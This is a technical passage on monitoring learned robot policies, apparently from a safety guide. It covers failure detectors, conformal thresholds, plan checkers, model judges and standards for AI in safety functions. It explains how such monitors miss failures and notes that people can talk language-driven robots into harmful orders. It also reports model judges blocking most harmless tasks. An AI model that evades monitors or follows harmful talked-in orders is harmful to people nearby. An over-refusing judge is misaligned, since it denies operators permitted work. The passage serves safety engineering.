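| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Momentum coherence (how steadily the motion keeps its direction) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
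| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Share of slow, smooth motion in the signal | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

These values come from 100 runs each for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 50 for ACT. Reversals were a useful sign of failure for all three policies, probably because a policy that keeps changing direction isn't making progress. Jerk was a good signal only for VQ-BeT, whose motion jumps when it switches between codes. Velocity violations were a weak signal for VQ-BeT and close to useless for the other two. With Diffusion Policy, runs with more violations succeeded slightly more often, which Gupta attributes to larger, more confident motions in successful runs.

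Gupta calls velocity checking the most common safety mechanism in the software that deploys such policies. The result is not a reason to drop it, because the study is about predicting task failure, not injury. An arm that packs every item correctly at 1.5 m/s counts as a complete success, even though it could badly injure a passer-by at that speed. A speed limit can therefore still be appropriate for preventing injury, but an absence of speed violations is not evidence that the policy is working.

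In the simulation, enforcing the limits lowered the success rate from 58% to 57% with Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% with VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% with ACT. None of these drops is statistically significant, although 50 runs are too few to rule out a real drop with ACT.

Gupta calculated each figure over a complete run, so the AUROC values don't show how early an alarm would come. A policy may also waver because it has already failed. The study covers three of the eleven architecture types Gupta lists and leaves out larger models such as OpenVLA. None of the signals in the table would detect a policy that moves smoothly to the wrong object.

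### Disagreement between successive predictions

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, an early detector for policies that generate action chunks. Sentinel compares the policy's previous chunk with its current one where the two overlap. For example, if the policy predicts 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before the policy predicts another 16, the last eight actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one.

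Comparing two single chunks would cause false alarms, because a policy may have two good routes around an obstacle and pick either. Sentinel therefore draws a whole batch of chunks each time and measures the statistical distance $\hat D$ between the old batch $\pi_i$ and the new one $\pi_{i+1}$ over their shared moments. It adds up these distances during the run:

$$\eta = \sum_i \hat D(\pi_i, \pi_{i+1})$$

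The alarm sounds when $\eta$ exceeds the total that 95% of successful runs stayed below.

This check can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong. In simulated tasks where most failures were of that kind, it caught only 44% of the failures. Sentinel adds a vision-language model that receives the video so far, the task description and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together, the check and the model caught 93% of the failures, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. On a real mobile robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. Its alarms came 9.6 s into the run on average. The vision-language model took 14 s per answer at the time. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

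### Unfamiliar camera images

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that uses two small networks to measure how unfamiliar an image is. The first network has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output on images from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on similar images, but the gap between them grows on unfamiliar ones, where the second network hasn't learned what the first will output. Both networks receive the policy's own compressed version of the image instead of raw pixels, which makes the gap a better indication of trouble for that policy.

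*EqC* (2026) points out that a policy may cope well with an unfamiliar scene, in which case a novelty alarm makes a person take over unnecessarily, and that runs in familiar scenes often fail because an object slips or is hidden from view. FIPER therefore calculates a second score from the actions. It draws a batch of action chunks, sorts the predicted positions into bins and calculates their entropy, which is low if the predictions cluster around a few options and high if they are widely scattered. FIPER sums each score over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

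Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run length, but also flagged 35% of the successful runs. A version that raises an alarm when either score is high caught 93% after 20% of the run length and flagged 57% of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest this more sensitive version where a failure could endanger people, but stopping more than half of the successful runs would make it impractical for work such as packing.

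### Activations inside the policy

*SAFE* (2025) introduces a failure detector that uses the policy's activations. The developers first run a VLA on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure, without having to mark when a run went wrong. Each time the VLA produces actions, the detector copies its final-layer activations, and a network of one or two layers converts them into a score. Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. One version adds up the scores as the run proceeds, and another uses a network with a memory of earlier steps.

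The method relies on the observation that when VLAs fail, their activations tend to fall in the same region even if the tasks differ. A detector trained on some tasks can therefore work on others. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, its AUROC was 0.81 on new runs of the training tasks and 0.78 on unseen tasks, where the best simpler method scored 0.74. The tests also included a real arm with 13 tasks, three of them unseen. In the failed examples shown, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

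The detector adds less than 1 ms to each prediction. Methods that need a batch of predictions add more time, since the VLA π0 takes about 1.5 times as long to draw ten samples as to draw one.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

All these detectors need a threshold, and most get it from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of successful runs. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold for each task to the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs. If the next successful run resembles those 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

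In general, for $n$ successful runs and an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ maxima, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For $n$ = 19 and $\alpha$ = 0.05, $k$ is 19. Sentinel and FIPER each used ten runs on real robots, and with ten runs no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. *SAFE* uses a version whose threshold changes during the run, because even a successful run's score usually varies with time.

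The guarantee covers successful runs only:

$$P(\text{alarm at any time} \mid \text{successful run}) \le \alpha$$

This guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, since a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 19 runs can produce a worse threshold.

The guarantee no longer holds once new runs stop resembling the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed surroundings, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use. If the cartons at the packing bench are replaced with glossy ones, every score may rise, and the false-alarm rate could be 5% or 50%.

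FIPER's results illustrate the gap. Its thresholds were set for false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, averaging 5.5%, but with the two threshold types that the guarantee covers, it flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs in tests that included changed scenes. The 35% reported above comes from a third threshold type, which has no guarantee but catches more failures.

One remedy is to include changes in the calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds distracting objects and reworded instructions to some runs, then trains and calibrates a SAFE detector on those runs too. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. On a real arm driven by π0 in strongly changed scenes, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, partly because more than half of the runs failed.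 With another policy, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the guarantee for arbitrary changes.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise frequent false alarms. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 runs per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. A simple detector using one layer's activations separated the steps just before a failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972, but it also averaged 3.32 warnings per episode on runs with clean images.

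The threshold explains much of this. Mahato and Ren set it so that 5% of individual steps exceed it, whereas the surgical example limits the share of whole runs that do. Each warning lasts three steps, and warnings cover 2.63% of all steps, which implies about 380 steps per run. At 5%, about 19 steps exceed the threshold in an average run, enough for several warnings.

The figure of 3.32 is rough because warnings were counted on the same runs used to set the detector's threshold. Also, 43% of those clean runs failed, so some warnings may have been justified. The 0.972 is probably too high because the training and test runs started from the same scenes. AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered.

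Even a good detector with a threshold for whole runs produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose the packing arm makes 1,000 runs and 2% of them fail. The detector catches 90% of the failures and flags 5% of the successful runs:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | 20 | 18 |
| Successful | 980 | 49 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **67** |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are real. This share falls as the policy improves. If only 0.5% of runs fail, the same detector raises about 54 alarms, and fewer than five are real. Staff who find nothing wrong after eleven of every twelve alarms will soon press reset without checking.

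The detector can still save time overall. If checking an alarm takes one minute and clearing up after an undetected failure takes ten, the 67 checks take 67 minutes and catching the 18 failures saves up to 180, provided the alarms come before the damage.

### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on what a false alarm costs and what the arm is doing at that moment.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
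|---|---|---|
| Slow to 0.25 m/s | A few seconds | The arm continues the wrong action |
| Stop and keep the grip | An interrupted run | The policy may repeat the failure after the restart |
| Ask a worker for help | A minute of someone's time | The worker comes within the arm's reach |
| Hand over to a remote operator | The operator's attention | The operator needs time to understand the scene |

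Because 49 of the packing bench's 67 alarms were false, the first response to an alarm should disrupt work as little as possible. The arm can slow down while a slower, more accurate check examines the scene, and stop only if that check confirms the problem. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a similar order to save computing time. A small network monitors the policy's activations continuously, and defences that need more computation run only after it detects a problem.

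The software can also reject a doubtful action chunk and have the policy generate another. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each chunk before the robot executes it. In simulation, this raised average task success from 31% to 38%. The checker let through 2% of the chunks it should have rejected.

Crude responses to a detected failure can make things worse. Mahato and Ren tried sending a dummy action, repeating the last action and ending the run, and note that none of these diagnoses the scene or recovers the task. With part of the image covered, the detector ended about 91 of 100 runs. Only 83 had failed without intervention, so it probably ended at least eight that would have succeeded. Repeating the last action would be dangerous near people if that action was a movement towards the aisle.

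The certified standstill monitoring has to be active before anyone reaches in to help, because a policy that has just triggered a request for help is the most likely to behave unexpectedly. Like the other learned components, the detector may tighten a limit but never loosen one.

### How early the alarm has to come

An alarm prevents damage only if the arm can still stop in time. Suppose the policy's network runs every 400 ms and the detector waits for two high scores in a row to avoid false alarms. If the failure begins just after an image, the second high score comes 0.8 s later. With another 0.1 s for the electronics and 0.35 s for braking, the arm stops 1.25 s after the failure began. At full speed it travels

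$$1.5 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 \times 0.35 \approx 1.6\ \text{m}$$

in that time. An arm hovering over an empty carton leaves plenty of time for such a detector. A 3 kg item that slips from the gripper 80 cm above the floor lands after 0.4 s, before the second score exists.

Longer confirmation periods reduce false alarms but delay real ones. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. For one of its policies, a frame spans ten robot steps, so confirmation takes at least 20 steps after the first high score, or 0.67 s at 30 steps a second. Checking a chunk in advance avoids this wait, but the check also takes time. *Pre-VLA* takes 184 ms per chunk, during which the packing arm would either pause or travel 28 cm.

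Published detection times can look better than they are. Sentinel's evaluation counts any alarm in a failed run as a detection, so a chance alarm in the first second looks like an early warning. The surgical-robot paper counts only alarms at or after the marked start of the failure and reports earlier ones separately. *FailureSpot* (2026) also compares its alarm times with the true start of the failure. A buyer should ask for this comparison, and for the slowest detection times as well as the average, since damage is most likely when detection is slowest.

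### Why detectors protect the task better than people

The main obstacle is that the training labels record only whether the task succeeded, so a run in which the arm packs the box but bruises a passer-by counts as a success. If that run is in the calibration set, it also helps define what the detector treats as normal. A person in the aisle may make the camera image unfamiliar, but if people walked past during the successful runs, the detector treats their presence as normal and raises no alarm, however close they come.

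A detector that misses 10% of failures is useful for keeping tape in the right boxes, but as a safeguard for people it would let one in ten dangerous runs continue. Conformal prediction does not limit this miss rate. Like other software monitors, detectors also usually depend on the same camera and computer as the policy.

These detectors are better suited to stoppages and damage, because a stalled arm, a missed grasp or a crushed carton is exactly what the labels describe, and an occasional undetected failure wastes only some stock or time. Catching such failures early could also keep people away from the arm, since workers have to reach into its working area to clear every jam. But false alarms bring workers to the bench too. Without a detector, 20 failures in 1,000 runs lead to 20 visits. If every alarm calls someone over, the same runs lead to 69 visits, of which 67 are for alarms and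 two are for failures the detector missed. An automatic second check before anyone is called would remove most of the extra visits.

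## Checking a language model's plans before the robot acts

The packing arm can do exactly what it was told and still hurt someone. If the planner's instruction is "put the box cutter in the carton" and the arm does so smoothly, a failure detector would not normally raise an alarm, and the customer who opens the carton could be cut. The danger comes from what the instruction means, so a monitor has to check the instruction itself, preferably before the arm moves.

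### Hazards that motion limits miss

*RoboSafe* (2025) presents a checker for robots driven by vision-language models and distinguishes contextual from temporal risks. A contextual risk is an ordinary action that the scene makes dangerous, such as turning on a microwave with a metal fork inside. A temporal risk comes from the sequence of actions, as when a robot turns on a stove, starts its next task and never turns the stove off.

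The robot presses the microwave's button with the same few newtons in either case, so a force limit can't distinguish the two. A zone can't help with the stove because the robot may be in another room when the fire starts. A certified stop could make things worse by halting the robot on its way back to turn the stove off. Limits on motion also don't catch a wrong choice of object, such as when the robot picked up a knife instead of a peeler.

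Checking a plan's meaning, in turn, is too slow to prevent a collision, so Kim and colleagues propose two gates. A decision gate screens plans and sends rejected ones back to the planner. An action gate below it enforces physical limits with filters like those described earlier.

### Restricting the planner to known skills

An allow-list is the simplest decision gate. The engineer defines the skills that the planner may call and the permitted values for each parameter, and ordinary code rejects everything else. A list for the packing bench might look like this:

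| Skill | Permitted parameters |
|---|---|
| Pick | An item on the current order, from the supply tray only |
| Place | Cartons 1 to 4; release height of at most 5 cm |
| Close lid | Cartons 1 to 4, in the guarded press only |
| Ask for help | Any message |

If the planner outputs "pass the knife to the worker", the code rejects it without needing any rules about knives, because the list of skills doesn't include handing things over. SafeDec, one of the defences listed in the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), applies constraints earlier, while the model is still generating its output.

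An allow-list checks each call separately, so it allows an aerosol can and a heating pad to be packed in the same carton if both are on the order. It also checks only the object's name, so "pick tape" passes even though the policy may then grasp the cutter lying beside the tape. Catching this error requires a camera check after the grasp, before the arm leaves the tray.

### From a sentence to a blocked step

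Rules about combinations and sequences need a more expressive language. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as □ for "at every step" and ◇ for "at this step or a later one". The rule that a robot must turn off any stove it has turned on becomes

$$\square\,(\text{stove on} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{stove off})$$

A robot that turns the stove off next week satisfies this formula, so a useful version also sets a deadline.

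Suppose a kitchen robot has to follow the rule "never carry a hot pan over a person". For every object $x$ and every person $p$, the formula is

$$\square\,\neg\big(\text{holding}(x) \wedge \text{pan}(x) \wedge \text{hot}(x) \wedge \text{over}(x,p)\big)$$

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Each term then needs a definition that software can test. "Hot" might mean a surface above 50 °C, or any pan that has been on a lit stove in the last half-hour. "Over" might mean a horizontal gap of less than 0.3 m between the pan and the person. The checker works through the plan and predicts the state at each step:

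| Planned step | Holding a hot pan | Smallest gap to a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the stove | No | 0.2 m | Allowed |
| Lift the pan | Yes | 1.5 m | Allowed |
| Carry it across the dining table | Yes | 0.1 m | Blocked |
| Put it on the counter | Yes | 1.2 m | Not reached |

The checker returns the reason to the planner, which might propose a route around the table with a gap of 0.9 m. The checker has to test the whole plan before the robot takes the first step. If it tested one step at a time, the robot would already be holding the hot pan when the checker blocked a later step.

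The formula is only as good as its translation from the sentence, and plausible translations can be wrong in either direction.

| Error in the translation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| "Pan" covers only objects labelled as pans | A baking tray full of hot fat passes |
| An unknown temperature counts as cold | A pan straight from the oven passes |
| "Over" means directly above | A pan beside a seated person's face passes |
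| The condition about people is missing | The robot may never lift a hot pan, so it leaves the food to burn |
| The checker tests only the start and end of a movement | The path across the table passes |

All of these produce valid formulas, so a logic solver will accept them. If a language model translates the rules, a person should test the formulas on example scenes, including some that the rule should allow.

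The last error in the table is difficult to prevent at the planning level because an instruction such as "carry the pan to the counter" doesn't specify a path. The policy chooses one later. The checker can reject a destination, but only a filter on the motion commands can keep the pan away from people along the way. That filter therefore has to enforce the rule too, by applying a keep-out region around each person whenever the gripper holds something hot.

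The survey lists two recent checkers of this kind. LogicGuard uses temporal logic to critique plans, and its developers tested it only in simulation. SafeGate combines safety contracts for tasks with an automatic solver, and its tests included a real robot.

### Written rules and model judges

Many rules are hard to express as formulas, so an engineer can instead write them in plain language in the planner's prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution and examines the trade-off between universal and specific rules. Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, covers almost everything, but the model has to work out what could cause an injury. A specific rule such as "Never put metal in a microwave" is easy to apply but does not cover putting a sealed jar in one.

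The paper tests whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are desirable. The model receives each instruction with its context, and sometimes an image, and judges it with or without a constitution. Agreement with people doesn't show that a robot will follow the rules when it acts. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) report in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that adding a safety constraint to a VLA's instruction can have little effect on its actions.

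A separate model can also judge each plan or scene. PROTEA, another system in the survey, uses an independent language model this way and has results only from simulation. A judge may detect a hazard that no rule covers, but it may also flag harmless actions, and nobody can prove its answers correct.

### RoboSafe compared with simpler checks

RoboSafe uses a guard model to write safety rules and ordinary code to apply them. Before each action, the guard model lists the visible objects with properties such as sharpness, and retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier situations. It then writes short logical tests, such as checking that the held object is not a knife, fork or hammer. A Python interpreter runs the tests and blocks the action if any of them detects a risk.

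For temporal risks, RoboSafe derives rules from the instruction at the start of the task. A prerequisite rule requires one action before another, such as removing the fork before turning on the microwave. An obligation rule sets a deadline for a later action, and an adjacency rule requires one action immediately after another. If the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan.

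The experiments used three planning agents built on GPT-4o in a simulated household. The table gives averages over the three agents.

| Check | Hazardous plans carried out | Safe plans for long tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 10% | 96% |
| Safety rules in the prompt (Poex) | 75% | 9% | 39% |
| Hand-written formal rules (AgentSpec) | 66% | 9% | 91% |
| Model judge (ThinkSafe) | 8% | 6% | 24% |
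| RoboSafe | 5% | 37% | 89% |

The model judge blocked hazards almost as well as RoboSafe, but the robot completed only a quarter of its harmless tasks, too few to be useful. The hand-written rules interfered little with ordinary work but let two thirds of the hazardous plans through. RoboSafe did best overall, although the agents still failed to produce a safe plan for 63% of the long tasks. The results for long tasks are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each agent attempted only about 50.

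RoboSafe's logic is also less reliable than it looks, because the same model describes the scene and writes the test. If the guard misses the fork in the microwave, the code will still run correctly and allow the action. RoboSafe saves new tests to memory if they run without an error, even if they are wrong, so a bad rule could affect later tasks. The memory's eight initial cases came from the same benchmark as the evaluation tasks, although from a separate part of it.

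Obligation rules count steps instead of seconds, so a rule to turn off the stove within two steps allows any amount of time if the second step is slow. If a protective stop halts the robot just after it lights the stove, there may be no next step to trigger the check. A timer on the stove is a better safeguard.

In the physical demonstration, a small arm was to swing a knife around in one task and, in the other, drop a wooden cube on a person lying below. RoboSafe stopped both tasks, but only after the arm had picked up the object, so in the first task the arm was left holding the knife. Blocking an action therefore doesn't necessarily put the robot in a safe state.

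### How well models recognise danger

Any check that depends on a model is limited by how well the model can assess physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) measures this with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based partly on injury reports from US hospitals. ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a physical limit of the robot.

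In the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate about the effects of actions, which matter more for checking a plan. The top score was 74% for judging how an action would change the risk and 66% for judging how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. Most models also did worse on video than on text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5.

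Models did even worse on the image tasks. A typical task tells the model that each of the robot's arms can lift 10 kg and asks it to point to the objects the robot can safely handle. Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. This is a reason for a planner at the packing bench to look up each item's weight in the product database instead of estimating it from a camera image.

Those models date from 2025. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model that the company calls its safest robotics model on this benchmark, according to IT Brief UK. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. These are the developer's own tests. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to a planner's actual work. It tests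 whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

Hansen and Xu also describe ER 2 stopping a humanoid when someone is nearby and automatically restarting it once the area is clear. At the packing bench, the planner could request a stop but not a restart.

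### Eleven models as judges, and one filter for many rules

Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on the narrower question of whether a robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone. They used 250 images with a failure and 250 without, all from simulated tabletop tasks. Each image combined a view of the scene with one from the robot's wrist, and the prompt named the objects to avoid. The table shows five of the eleven models.

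| Model | Failures recognised | Non-failures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% |

The model with the highest overall accuracy missed more than 40% of failures. RoboBrain2.0 caught more failures but also flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless images. Cosmos v3 Super labeled every image harmless and still scored 50% overall, so buyers should ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. The task is difficult partly because a single image doesn't show where an object was at the start.

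Adding a second judge might help less than expected. If the errors of Gemini and GPT-5.5 were independent, both would miss the same failure 0.436 × 0.472 = 21% of the time. The real figure is likely higher because both models probably make errors on the same images, such as those where the gripper hides the object.

The same study trained a single safety filter that takes its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle". It scores and replaces commands much like the learned filters for the bag of sweets, but its scores also depend on the sentence. The study trained it with exact distances from the simulator instead of the model judges' verdicts, which were too unreliable.

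Over 50 scenes of a pick-and-place task, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%.

The wording of the rule affected which object the robot touched. In pick-and-place scenes where the controller steered first towards one object and then towards another, the arm touched the object the rule didn't name in 74% of runs and the one it named in 26%. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 60% and 52%, so most of the difference disappeared.

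In another test, the target was a cylinder but the instruction used the word "cube". The filter still led the robot to grasp the right objects in the right order in 64% of runs, apparently by relying on colour. Tabbara and colleagues note that whether the filter should have refused depends on what the user meant. Refusing is the better default for a safety rule such as "avoid the glass bottle", because a bottle that isn't visible may be hidden behind a carton.

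### Verdicts that go out of date

Even a correct verdict describes the scene as it was when the camera took the image. Suppose a judge at the packing bench needs 1 s per image and starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last. Each verdict is 1 s old when it arrives and 2 s old when the next one replaces it. A person can walk 3.2 m in 2 s, so a verdict of "nobody is near the arm" does not justify moving the arm faster. "There is no fork in the microwave" remains useful for longer, provided nobody opens the door. Each verdict should include the time of its image and an expiry time based on how quickly the fact it describes could change.

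Published delays don't always cover the whole time from image to verdict. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 s to check and execute an action, compared with 0.13 s without the check. The 0.02 s difference seems too short to include a reply from a vision-language model, so a builder should measure the whole delay on the actual robot.

Software can also widen the safety margin as a verdict ages. Suppose an obstacle needs a margin of $r_o$ if it is an object and $r_p$ if it is a person. With $q$ as the estimated probability that it is a person and $\tau$ as the verdict's age, the margin is

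$$r(\tau) = r_o + q(\tau)\,(r_p - r_o), \qquad q(\tau) = q_0 + (q_v - q_0)\,e^{-\tau/T}$$

The verdict sets $q$ to $q_v$, and $q$ then returns towards a cautious default $q_0$ at a speed set by $T$. With illustrative margins of 5 cm and 50 cm, a default of 0.7, an "object" verdict that sets $q$ to 0.1, and $T$ = 1 s, the margin is 27 cm one second after the image is taken and 33 cm after two seconds. If the software counted from the verdict's arrival instead, the margin would be only 9.5 cm when the verdict arrived.

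A preprint from August 2026 reports a test of this method on a small tabletop arm and acknowledges making that timing error. In one of the six physical runs that trusted the latest verdict, the tool entered the detected outline of a box after the detector had lost track of the box for four control cycles. This did not happen in any of the three runs with an ageing margin, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Those three runs also had an extra fixed buffer of 12 mm. In simulation, the ageing margin was safer than trusting the latest verdict, but the difference disappeared when both methods had the same buffer.

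Two details of the method would need to change before it is used near people. After a "person" verdict, the margin shrinks as the verdict ages, because $q$ falls back towards the default. It would be safer to keep the larger margin until a new verdict arrives. The preprint's software also counted an unreadable answer from the model as "no hand visible", but an unreadable or missing answer should trigger the cautious response. Neither change affects the certified separation distance, which has to hold whatever the judge's verdict.

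### Separate guardrails or safety training

Researchers disagree about whether these checks should be separate from the planner. The alternative is to train the planner not to propose dangerous steps. Jindal and colleagues trained models on examples of reasoning about a robot's physical limits. These models followed such limits better than every frontier model the team tested. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also describes a model that itself reasons explicitly about safety violations.

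The practical argument for training the planner is that if it avoids a hazard from the start, its plan doesn't have to be blocked, and the robot isn't left holding a hot pan while it waits for a new one. A trained model can also account for circumstances that no rule covers. In RoboSafe's comparison, the separate judge stopped most harmless tasks, which supports the case for training.

Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but object that when it fails, for example in a scene unlike any in the training data, nothing stops the model's unsafe commands from reaching the motors. A separate guardrail can block the action, and engineers can test and update the guardrail without retraining the planner. The advantage is smaller when the guardrail is another large model, because it may miss the same hazards as the planner.

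Few developers defend either position in its pure form. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Developers still disagree about how much a builder can rely on the trained layer. The measured error rates are a reason to rely on it very little where a mistake could injure someone, but it can still reduce how often the other layers have to act.

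At the packing bench, rules that an engineer can state exactly, such as the allow-list, the weight limits and the ban on packing certain items together, belong in ordinary code. People can talk language-driven robots into following harmful orders, but no instruction can change a list that the planner has no permission to edit. Training and a model judge can cover the hazards that nobody has written down. When developers replace the planner, they have to test the new model's trained-in safety from the beginning, but the allow-list still applies to whatever it proposes.

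## Using AI to detect people in a safety function

So far, every trained model at the packing bench has been outside the certified safety functions. It is a separate question whether the safeguard itself can use a trained model, such as a network that stops the arm when it recognises a person in a camera image. The safeguard still works if the policy fails, but there may be no other protection if the network inside the safeguard fails.

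### Why robot makers want it

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in its plane, so it can't tell a leg from a pallet. If 40 driverless carts an hour pass the packing bench and each stops the arm for 10 s, the bench loses 11% of its working time to stops that protect no one.

Mobile robots can lose more time to false detections. NVIDIA describes autonomous forklifts that slow to a crawl or stop inside trailers because their onboard sensors mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles. Digit 5 needs to recognise people to choose between moving aside and sitting down.

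A network that recognises people could add stops to those the scanner triggers, or cancel stops that seem unnecessary. Suppose the scanner fails to report a person once in a million approaches, and the network misses one person in a thousand:

| What the network may do | The arm fails to stop if | Probability per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the scanner fails | 10⁻⁶ |
| Add a stop | both fail | 10⁻⁹, if their errors are independent |
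| Cancel a stop | either fails | about 10⁻³ |

Letting the network add stops follows the rule that learned components may only tighten a limit, but it doesn't recover any lost time. Letting it cancel stops does save time, but makes the whole safeguard about as unreliable as the network.

### Where functional-safety methods fit poorly

The PFH covers component failures, but a network can miss a person while every component works. For example, if a worker in a dark jacket crouches in front of dark cartons, the network may report an empty aisle even though the camera delivers a sharp image and the processor calculates correctly. Self-tests don't detect this error because no component has failed.

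Including such misses in the calculation shows how rare they would have to be. If 30 people an hour approach the packing bench, staying within the upper limit for PL d requires a miss probability per approach of at most

$$p \le \frac{10^{-6}}{30} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-8},$$

or one miss in 30 million approaches. A network that missed one person in 10,000 would miss someone about every two weeks of continuous running. Not every miss would cause an injury, since most people stay out of the arm's path, but that can't make up for a factor of 3,000.

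Taking several images as a person approaches the robot helps less than it seems, because the same cause, such as a dark jacket, can make the network miss the person in every image. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of images and receives five images before the person is too close. If the errors were independent, it would miss the person in all five images only once in 10 billion approaches. But if one in a hundred missed images has a cause that lasts for the whole approach, it misses the person in all five about once in 10,000 approaches.

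Correlated errors also weaken the second channel on which Category 3 normally relies. Two networks that each miss one person in 1,000 would both miss one person in a million if their errors were independent. If the second network also misses 5% of the people the first one misses, both miss one in 20,000. NVIDIA's robot computer allows developers to pair different processors for redundancy, but if both run the same network, the pairing reveals only processor faults. Radar is a better second channel because clothing colour doesn't affect it.

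The last difficulty is specifying what the system must detect. Engineers can test a laser scanner with a rod of known diameter and reflectivity, but nobody can define "person" so exactly for a camera image, so the training images serve as the specification. Whoever selected and labelled them also decided, perhaps without noticing, how well the network would recognise someone in a wheelchair, on a ladder or half hidden behind cartons. A reviewer can't check a network against two million images the way they would check code against a written specification. New training images also change the specification, so the developer has to review them as carefully as a new written one.

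### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

Standards bodies distinguish between using AI inside a safeguard and putting conventional safeguards around an AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers both, as well as the use of AI to develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements to certify against.

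TR 5469 classifies AI by technology and by use. The technology classes depend on how well developers can show that a model has the properties it needs:

- Class I: existing functional-safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

The usage levels describe how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The examples here apply them to the packing bench.

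| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens for diagnosis |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions | A tool that helps write the safety software |
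| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A policy that makes the certified stop act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it | A model on another computer that forecasts orders |

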